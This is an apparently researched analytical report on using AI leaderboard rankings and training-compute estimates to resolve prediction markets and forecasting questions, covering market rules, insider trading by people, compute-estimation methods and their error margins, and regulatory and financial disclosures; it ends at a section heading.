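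LIBOR is only a partial parallel to AI benchmarks. Banks estimated the interest rates on loans they often hadn't taken out, so outsiders had little to check the estimates against, whereas a benchmark score comes from a test that others may be able to repeat. AI developers also have no known positions in contracts on their own scores. They more closely resemble the banks that wanted to look healthy during the financial crisis, because a developer gains from its reputation whether or not anyone bets on the result.

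### Betting on the Arena leaderboard

People do bet large sums on AI rankings. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026), monthly markets on which company has the best model drew between $2.9 million and $36.3 million each on Polymarket from August 2025 to October 2026. They add up to about $202 million. Similar markets on Kalshi, an exchange under US federal regulation, came to about $12 million, although Kalshi's figures count volume differently. (DeFi Rate also carries promotions for both platforms.)

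Both settle on Arena's ranking of text models, but the wording differs. Under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms, a contract names one model and pays $1 if that model ranks first at 10 a.m. Eastern time on the chosen day. Ties go to the model with the higher Arena score, then the one with more votes, then the older one. Kalshi ignores later revisions of the leaderboard.

In Polymarket's main monthly markets, traders bet on a company rather than a model. For the end of 2026, Polymarket will check the ranking at noon and break ties by Arena score, using unrounded values if it can find them. If companies are still tied, alphabetical order decides. *Best AI model on June 20?*, a market on individual models, has a similar rule, so "claude-opus-4-6" would win a tie with "claude-opus-4-6-thinking" because it comes first alphabetically.

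These tie-breaks matter because the ranking Kalshi uses accounts for the margin of error. A model drops below first place only if another model is better by more than chance would easily explain, so several models can share first place. The contract then picks the one with the highest score, even though the difference is too small to separate them in the ranking. On November 24, 2026, Arena's top two text models were 11 points apart, at 1,539 and 1,528. Arena thinks a developer could gain about that much by privately testing 50 variants.

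A developer also affects these markets just by launching a model. In July, September and October 2026, every model listed in Kalshi's monthly market lost because an unlisted model finished first. Kalshi has also offered a contract that pays if a company has the top model on any day before a deadline, so a brief lead after a launch is enough for a payout.

Under US law, an exchange like Kalshi may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". The regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, advises exchanges that settle a contract on a private organisation's figure to check that the organisation limits the opportunity for manipulation, for example by forbidding its employees to trade. One contract on the best coding model settles on LiveBench, an independent benchmark. According to Solflare's *Which AI company will have the best coding model*, employees of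 the source and anyone with important non-public information may not trade it.

The second group should include many employees of AI developers. The first would include all of a developer's employees if the developer were the source. Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* terms, which cover contracts on whether a company will release a model, do name the company as the source agency. This is sensible because only the company can release the model, but it also means that some of the people who could trade on the question know or even decide the answer.

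The founder of a company that sells AI forecasts argues in Asterisk (2026) that the existing AI markets are of little use to anyone choosing a model or writing a regulation. He says many cover too short a period, and Arena's votes don't measure how well a model performs a task. If he is right, a distorted result mostly hurts the people who bet on it.

### Inside knowledge and manipulation

In one recorded case, OpenAI dismissed an employee who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI's policies forbid this. The company didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders don't know whether the trades concerned a benchmark, a launch date or something else.

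Kalshi published more about a case outside AI, in which an editor of MrBeast's videos traded about $4,000 on markets about those videos with "near-perfect" success. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi suspended him for two years, fined him $20,000 and alerted federal regulators, and that his employer fired him.

Trading on inside knowledge is unfair to the other traders, but it doesn't make the resolution wrong. It may even improve the forecast, because the price moves towards what the insider knows. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that prediction markets have openly tried to attract insiders for this reason. An employee who knew that a strong new model would launch before the end of the month could have bet against every model on Kalshi's list, and the price of each would have fallen towards its correct value of zero.

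Manipulation means changing the result itself. *When Content Becomes Confidential*, an article from the law firm Seward & Kissel, describes this as knowing the future "because you control the outcome". The banks manipulated LIBOR in this way. Neither of the dismissed employees is known to have changed a result, and there is no documented case of a developer changing a benchmark score to win a contract.

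An employee who decides which variant to release and when could profit from a bet on a monthly market, because delaying a release by a day could change who wins. But relatively few employees can make that decision, and the contracts are small for a company. Kalshi starts to pay special attention to a trader's position in a top-model contract at $25,000, an amount that might tempt an individual employee. First place on the leaderboard is probably worth far more to the company in sales and publicity, so it would have reasons to push for first place even if nobody were allowed to bet.

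## How are training-compute figures produced, and how far off can they be?

Outsiders can check a benchmark score by running the test again, but hardly anyone could afford to repeat a large training run. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million. People therefore usually calculate a model's training compute from a few facts about the model or the chips used to train it. Most of those facts come from the developer, and some developers publish almost none of them.

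### Counting the operations

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each token of text, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. During training, a backward pass then works out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

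Meta published both inputs for Llama 3.1 405B in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵.

Some models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and only those count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total. Using all 671 billion by mistake would give a figure 18 times too high and make it seem that DeepSeek-V3 took more compute than Llama.

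The formula leaves out some computation, such as comparing the tokens in a text with one another. The article *How DeepSeek Did It* gives 2,448 billion operations per token for Llama 3.1 405B and 250 billion for DeepSeek-V3. The formula gives 2,430 billion and 222 billion, so it is about 1% too low for Llama and 11% too low for DeepSeek, which are small errors for a compute estimate.

Researchers still use the formula to compare open models. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts Qwen3-8B at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model has only 8 billion parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so its total is about half of DeepSeek-V3's. Anyone can count the parameters of a model they can download, but they have to rely on the developer's figure for the number of tokens.

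### Counting the chips' time

The other standard method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × share of peak achieved

A chip's peak speed is its theoretical maximum. In a large training run, chips run below that speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to how the organisation fills its database of AI models, puts the typical speed at 30–50% of peak.

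Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, according to Willison. Meta used Nvidia's H100, which has a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and reported reaching 38% to 43% of it. With 41%, the calculation is:

(3.084 × 10⁷ hours) × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.41 = 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about a fifth more than Meta's figure. The chip-hours may include interruptions or work outside the main run. If all the chip-hours went into the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the chips averaged about 35% of their peak speed.

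For DeepSeek-V3, combining the two methods gives the share of their peak speed that the chips achieved. Pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800s. The share is the 3.29 × 10²⁴ operations divided by the most the chips could have done in that time. The result depends on which peak speed we use. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the H800 comes in a slower PCIe version and a faster SXM version.

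| Peak speed (operations per second) | Implied share of peak |
|---|---|
| 9.89 × 10¹⁴ (SXM, 16-bit) | 35% |
| 1.51 × 10¹⁵ (PCIe, 8-bit) | 23% |
| 1.98 × 10¹⁵ (SXM, 8-bit) | 17% |

Epoch AI got 23% by assuming the PCIe version. But DeepSeek's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes the SXM version, so 17% is the better figure for 8-bit work.

If an outsider had known only the chip-hours and assumed that DeepSeek reached a typical 30–50% of the SXM's 8-bit peak, they would have estimated between 5.7 × 10²⁴ and 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.7 to 2.9 times the figure from counting operations. So an estimate can be wrong by nearly a factor of three even when the chip-hours are exact. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about what share of peak performance the chips reached.

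Developers could also count operations differently. Chips often combine a multiplication and an addition into a single step, which Epoch AI counts as two FLOP. A developer who counted it as one would report half as much compute for the same run. Epoch doesn't adjust for precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one.

### What belongs in the total

The calculation for DeepSeek-V3 covers only pre-training. DeepSeek then spent 119,000 chip-hours teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 on post-training, which turns the raw model into a useful assistant. Together these two stages add less than 5% to the pre-training chip-hours. DeepSeek's total leaves out earlier research and experiments.

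Post-training has become much larger since then. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used to get about 100 times as much pre-training as post-training. That began to change around September 2024, when developers found they could greatly improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones.

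The six-operation formula doesn't fit this stage well. Producing a token takes only about two operations per parameter, and developers may train on some of the attempts and throw the rest away. An outsider would need to know how many tokens the model produced and how many the developer trained on.

Chip-hours are not much help either, because chips run less efficiently while a model is generating text, as it does during reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that H800s reach 15–35% of their peak in pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. If a developer spent equal chip time on both stages and reached 25% in pre-training but 5% in reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning would account for half of the time but only a sixth of the operations.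 "We spent half our compute on reinforcement learning" could therefore mean half of the chip time or half of the operations.

A large model can write training material for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama models during post-training. The 8-billion-parameter version took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to pre-train. Adding the large model's compute would make the total more than 50 times higher, well past the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act.

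Including the larger model's training compute in the smaller model's figure seems a strange way to describe a small model, and it can count the same work twice. DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills to V3 from a model in its R1 series (a technique called distillation), but R1 was itself a further-trained V3. On the other hand, leaving out the larger model omits compute that helped bring the smaller one to its level.

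A compute figure also depends on whether it includes experiments and abandoned runs. Most people who discuss compute thresholds mean only the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. For two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public, the shares were 12.3% (Z.ai) and 22.6% (MiniMax). Including all research computing would therefore make the cost four to ten times as large. The number of operations would probably grow by less, since experiments leave chips idle more often.

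A base model that the developer keeps training may be the hardest case for a forecasting question. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to pre-train a model, releases it after another 2 × 10²⁶ of reinforcement learning, and later adds 3 × 10²⁶ for a new version. The new version has had 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in all, but no single stage reached 10²⁷. Epoch AI includes the base model in a later model's total but records "finetuning" in a separate column, so it is somewhat unclear where a very large reinforcement-learning stage should be counted. In its counts of models above a threshold, Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model.

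### When the developer discloses almost nothing

Epoch AI labels its estimates by how uncertain they are. Each label stands for a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time:

- **Confident:** within a factor of 3 either way
- **Likely:** within a factor of 10
- **Speculative:** within a factor of 31

The "Confident" label is cautious for a model like Llama 3.1 405B, where the two methods give estimates that differ by about a fifth. But one missing detail can change an estimate far more. The developers of MedBERT, a small medical model, said they had trained it on one chip for a week but didn't say which number format they used, which could change the result by a factor of four. The label also describes the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and amount of data), so a model with a reliable compute figure may still have a low-confidence label.

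Sometimes a compute estimate is based only on a developer's remark about cost. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI inferred that the training took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

For some other models, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the new model's score on each curve and takes the median. When Epoch tested this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was too high by a factor of 4.6.

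The method overestimates compute for unusually efficient models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, clearly beat Llama 3 70B with about half the compute, which Epoch AI attributes to better design. Because the method infers training compute from benchmark scores, an exaggerated score could also raise the compute estimate, so the two kinds of figure are not always independent. Epoch doesn't use the method for reasoning models, because their high scores come partly from computing for longer when they answer.

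In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Eight of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no numerical estimate. Epoch included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. It could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached the threshold.

One entry shows how much can depend on judgement. The company Inflection said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10²⁴, below the 10²⁵ threshold. Epoch instead assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, for which the company had reported 1.0 × 10²⁵, because it outperformed that model. That is a reasonable guess, but it would have determined the answer to a forecasting question about the threshold.

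### Grok 4 and the models of 2026

Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 matters most to forecasters because it was the record when they began betting on 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch started from what it knew about Grok 3's training, made assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up that training, and estimated 246 million hours on H100 chips. It warns that xAI's statements are often vague and that both the hours and the FLOP are very uncertain.

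The two numbers are hard to reconcile. At the 16-bit peak, 246 million GPU-hours allow at most 8.8 × 10²⁶ operations, so xAI would have had to reach 57% of the peak, more than the usual 30–50%. If xAI used 8-bit numbers throughout, the share would be about 29%. It may have used a mixture of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, or one of the estimates may be inaccurate.

Reinforcement learning adds more uncertainty. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it had used ten times as much computing power on this stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Epoch AI put Grok 3's total at 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. If reinforcement learning was 1% of that and everything else stayed the same, Grok 4's total would be 5.0 × 10²⁶, in line with Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. If it was 13%, the total would be about 10²⁷. We can't tell from xAI's statement alone which is closer, and "computing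 power" could refer to chip time or to operations.

In July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. Growth may have slowed, at least for a while. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI got better results for its money by giving a smaller model more post-training. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more than either.

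Some developer may also have completed a larger run whose size outsiders can't determine. By late November 2026, Epoch AI had published new work on chip sales, data centres and companies' spending, but none of the posts it lists on AI scaling gives a training-compute estimate for a closed model released that year.

### What a factor of three does to a threshold

An error of a factor of three can put a compute estimate on the wrong side of a nearby threshold, even though it is smaller than the fivefold growth that frontier training compute has seen in a year.

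Errors in compute estimates multiply, so it makes sense to treat the logarithm of the true value as normally distributed around the logarithm of the estimate. If the 90% range is a factor of 3 either way, the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm is log₁₀(3) / 1.645 = 0.29. A threshold of 10²⁷ is twice an estimate of 5 × 10²⁶, and log₁₀(2) = 0.30. The threshold is therefore 1.04 standard deviations above the estimate, and the true value has about a 15% chance of exceeding it.

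The table gives the chance that a model really used more than 10²⁷ FLOP for several estimates and for each of Epoch's labels.

| Estimate | Confident (factor of 3) | Likely (factor of 10) | Speculative (factor of 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 1% | 13% | 22% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 15% | 31% | 37% |
| 8 × 10²⁶ | 37% | 44% | 46% |
| 2 × 10²⁷ | 85% | 69% | 63% |

A judge who goes by the estimate will answer no in the first three rows. If the estimate is labeled speculative, that answer has at least a 22% chance of being wrong. To be 90% sure of a yes, the judge would need an estimate of about 2.4 × 10²⁷ with the best label and about 1.5 × 10²⁸ with the worst.

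The risk of wrongly settling a question as "no" grows when several models are estimated to be just below the threshold. If four models each had a "Confident" estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ and the errors were independent, there would be a 48% chance that at least one had actually passed 10²⁷. The errors probably aren't independent, because many of the estimates share assumptions, so the true chance would be lower.

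### RAND's question on 10²⁷ FLOP

The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks, separately for US and non-US entities, whether a model will pass 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute before June 2027. RAND will use the developer's direct statement if there is one, and otherwise Epoch's estimate, regardless of its confidence label. An estimate of 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP marked "Speculative" would therefore count as a yes, although the chance that the model passed the threshold would be only about 52%.

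Giving the developer's figure priority over Epoch's makes some sense, because the developer has the records and Epoch may be guessing. But RAND's rules don't define which stages of training count, so the developer can choose which to include. If a company reported 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pre-training alone, that figure could override an Epoch estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁷ that included reinforcement learning.

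If the developer doesn't disclose a model's training compute, RAND's administrators wait for Epoch's estimate. They turn to other experts only if Epoch stops providing estimates altogether. The rules don't cover a model that Epoch lists without a number, as it did with o3. The rules also use the date of publication, so a model that finishes training in May 2027 and comes out in June doesn't count, although the question's title asks about training.

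RAND will void the question if it turns out that a model published before the question opened on September 17, 2025 had already used 10²⁷ FLOP in training. Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If Epoch's estimate for it is accurate to within a factor of three, there is about a 15% chance that a complete account of its training would void the question. This may never happen, since xAI would have to release the details first.

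RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a consensus of 81% for a US entity and 55% for a non-US one in mid-December 2025. The 55% looks high, because the largest estimate for a Chinese model on Epoch's list in mid-2025 was 3.6 × 10²⁵, for Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus, which is 1/28 of the threshold. Even with fivefold growth each year, it would take about two years to reach the threshold.

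### Metaculus' questions

Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and a deadline at the end of 2025. Metaculus annulled it in January 2025, when the combined forecast of 31 forecasters was 90%. It probably did so because President Trump had just revoked the executive order that required developers to report training runs of that size to the government, which left officials with no obvious occasion to determine whether a model had met the threshold.

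xAI released Grok 3 the following month. Epoch AI calls it the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP, and at 4.6 × 10²⁶ it would have passed even if the estimate were three times too high. The forecasters were almost certainly right about the technology, but they had been asked about a government's finding. A question that named Epoch's estimates as the source could have resolved yes.

Metaculus has two questions about the largest amount of compute. *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) appears to be about the true maximum, which would include secret runs. *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used in large* (2022) is only about the highest estimate. A judge can answer the second question by looking at a database, though the answer will change whenever someone revises an entry.

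A petaFLOPS-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Metaculus has resolved the question about the true maximum for some of its dates, and the results include 31,700 and 321,000 petaFLOPS-days. The larger result is about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with Epoch's estimates of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 5.0 × 10²⁵ for Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

Disagreements of that size matter much less here than for a yes-or-no question. For a date that has not yet resolved, the middle half of the forecast on Metaculus runs from 7 million to 1.1 billion petaFLOPS-days, or about 6 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ FLOP, so the top of the range is more than 150 times the bottom. If the judge's figure is off by a factor of three, a forecaster who gave a range that wide will gain or lose some points, but the result will still distinguish forecasters who expected rapid growth from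 those who expected very little.

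## Which compute disclosures can outsiders check?

The reliability of a compute estimate depends on the facts behind it, which developers disclose to different audiences. Anyone can read a technical report. Regulators may have to keep what they receive confidential, and investors can sue over false disclosures. The best-supported figures tend to cover a company's total spending or chips, whereas forecasters usually ask about one model.

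| Disclosure | Who receives it | What backs it | Compute of a single model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report or launch post | Everyone | The developer's reputation | Sometimes |
| EU documentation | The AI Office | Fines | Yes, but confidential |
| California and New York safety reports | Partly the public | State penalties | No |
| Share-offering documents | Everyone | Auditors and investors' lawsuits | No |
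| Satellite images, permits, chip sales | Anyone who collects them | Several separate records | Only a ceiling |

### What developers volunteer

Meta and DeepSeek published parameter counts, training tokens and chip-hours for the models discussed earlier. Outsiders can partly check these figures against each other, because a developer that understated its training tokens would also have to understate its chip-hours or seem unusually inefficient.

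Few leading developers publish this much. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led from Stanford, scores companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 to about 40 in the 2025 edition, though the researchers had also changed some of the indicators. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Training compute was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. A high score shows only that a company published the information, since the researchers don't check whether it is accurate.

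### What the EU collects

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that amount or learning that it will. It must also keep documentation that includes the model's training compute and training time, and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

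Under the Act's preamble, training compute covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, which is more than many developers include in their own figures. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let a developer count operations or estimate compute from chip time, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. This margin is far tighter than the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for its best estimates. With a 30% margin, a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could still have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold of 10²⁵, but a reported figure above about 1.4 × 10²⁵ or below 7.6 × 10²⁴ would show which side of the threshold the model was on.

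Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A figure in the EU documentation is therefore probably more trustworthy than one in a launch post.

Forecasters will rarely see it, though. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it also has to protect trade secrets, and the list need not include any compute figures. Nor does the list reliably show which models are above 10²⁵ FLOP, because the Commission can add a smaller model for other reasons, such as its number of users, and a developer can argue that a larger one should be exempt. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data, but it gives the amount of data only in bands too wide for a useful compute estimate.

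### American rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The largest must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. None of these documents has to state the model's compute. A safety report for a new model doesn't prove that it used more than 10²⁶ operations either, because developers publish similar reports for smaller models.

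New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same threshold and also concentrates on safety plans and incidents.

The federal government came closer to collecting the numbers themselves. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the one behind Metaculus' annulled question, covered training runs and also required companies to tell the Department of Commerce about any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips. At 40% of its peak speed, such a cluster would take 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. The department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order. The reports would have gone to officials rather than the public.

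### What companies tell investors

A company has to publish its accounts before it sells shares to the public. Buyers in the United States can sue if the offering document contains a materially false statement, generally without proving that the company lied on purpose. The regulator doesn't vouch for the numbers, and the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a required warning that claiming otherwise is a criminal offence. Auditors examine the annual accounts, but figures for part of a year usually get a lighter review.

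MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to their offering documents, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu used these totals to estimate the share spent on final training runs.

Nothing else in that calculation came from the companies' filings. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by converting Epoch AI's compute estimates for models released about a quarter later into dollars, at an assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. MiniMax had disclosed so little about its video model Hailuo 02 that their estimate of its training cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%. Z.ai's total covers computing services bought from others but not the company's own hardware.

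Outsiders can still use a filing like MiniMax's to rule out very large training runs, even if they know nothing about the company's models. At $1.50 per chip-hour, $141 million pays for 94 million chip-hours. If MiniMax had spent all of that on a single run and reached 35% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed, the run would have used about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even at the full 8-bit peak, it would have used 6.7 × 10²⁶. So unless MiniMax paid much less than $1.50 per chip-hour, it did not train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP on that year's budget.

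### Anthropic's filing and OpenAI's

Anthropic published its own offering document on October 26, 2026. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. This is a much larger disclosure than MiniMax's or Z.ai's, but less specific about research.

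Anthropic treats its computing as one shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* subtracted $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and up to $640 million for free use from Anthropic's compute spending. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic didn't break down its computing by chip type or give a figure for power.

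The ceiling that was useful for MiniMax is too high to be useful here. With Denain and Wu's prices and efficiencies for pre-training on Nvidia chips, $5.93 billion would buy between 1 × 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the largest run took a tenth of the money, it stayed below 10²⁷. If it took half, it could have ended up on either side. (Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's chips, which may cost less for the same work.)

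Outsiders can use the filing to check earlier press reports. Epoch AI had relied on reporting by The Information, which implied that Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving customers. The Wall Street Journal's account of the filing, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives $7.3 billion. The press-based figure was only about 7% lower, and the two may not cover the same costs. For a company's total compute spending, good reporting can reasonably stand in for the accounts until they come out.

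The first public version of the filing also left some figures blank, including Anthropic's total commitments to buy and lease computing. Tom's Hardware added up the deals named in the filing and got $782 billion to $807 billion. The amended version gave about $895.4 billion for all purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A forecasting question about the total that closed between the two versions would have had to rely on the press estimate, which was about 10% to 13% below the later figure.

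Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19 and now has to publish accounts every quarter. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that its compute spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Forecasters could reasonably use these figures to settle questions, as long as the company keeps reporting the cost in the same way.

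OpenAI has no public equivalent yet. It submitted an offering document to the regulator in June 2026 (Wehner 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*), but the document is confidential. OpenAI would have to make it public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) puts the planned listing in the first half of 2027.

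OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 reached the public through a leak to the press. The newsletter capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, reports costs of $34 billion, close to half of them paid to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. Those payments don't measure compute directly. The leaked figures also lack some of the protection audited figures usually have, because OpenAI hasn't offered them to investors as a basis for buying shares.

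### From a power connection to a ceiling

Data centres are hard to hide because satellite images show their construction and cooling equipment. The size of the cooling equipment indicates how much heat the chips can give off, and therefore how much electricity they can use. Permits and grid connections give further estimates of the power supply. These sources can disagree. In spring 2025, environmental lawyers published aerial photographs of 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus 1 site in Memphis, although the company had applied for a permit for only 15.

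An outsider who knew only that Colossus 1 can draw about 300 megawatts from the grid could estimate its compute by dividing that figure by the power needed per chip, including the rest of the server and the cooling. OpenAI's data centres give a rough value for power per chip, because OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its total power capacity over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts those figures into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. OpenAI needed about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2024 and 1.1 kilowatts a year later, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

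At the older rate, 300 megawatts supports about 190,000 H100-equivalents, and at the newer one about 275,000. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000. So power alone gives the right order of magnitude, but the estimate can be a third too low if the outsider is wrong about the age of the chips.

If all 300,000 ran at their 16-bit peak for 90 days, they would perform:

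300,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × (7.78 × 10⁶ seconds) = 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

At a more realistic 30–50% of peak, the total is between 7 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷. A model trained only at Colossus 1, in 16-bit arithmetic and within those 90 days, can't have used much more than that.

A training run could easily have used less compute than the ceiling calculated from a site's chip count and peak speed. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, 246 million chip-hours, is only 34 days of work for 300,000 chips. The same chips could have spent the rest of the time running experiments, training other models or answering customers' questions, and a satellite image would look the same. The ceiling can also be too low, because developers sometimes spread a training run over several sites, and 8-bit arithmetic would double the peak speed. In 2026 xAI rented the whole of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, so outsiders who can see the building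 also need to see the contract to know whose models the chips are training.

### Chip sales and company totals

Chip sales can be used to estimate the world's total AI computing capacity. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. About 16 million of those were in use by then if chips take three months to get running, or about 12 million if they take six. Sales figures are also available fairly quickly. By November 4, 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* had estimated Broadcom's third-quarter shipments of Google's chips at about 2 million H100-equivalents.

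Outsiders have a harder time tracing where the chips went. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling worth about $3 billion. Even when sales are legal, outsiders can often learn only who owns the chips. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but it divided it among its cloud customers, services such as recommendations, and Google DeepMind.

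Epoch AI combines power figures, financial reports, analysts' estimates and data-centre research to estimate how much compute each developer uses. The last column of the table, calculated from Epoch's central estimates, shows how long each developer would need for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP if it used all its chips at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
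|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 17 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 18 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 25 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 29 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 48 |

SpaceXAI's compute estimate has the narrowest range because most of its chips were in two well-studied data centres. Google DeepMind's has one of the widest because outsiders have to guess its share of Google's total. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, there is only about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more compute than Google DeepMind, so outsiders could not have reliably settled a question about which had more, even after the fact.

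### Which questions these records can settle

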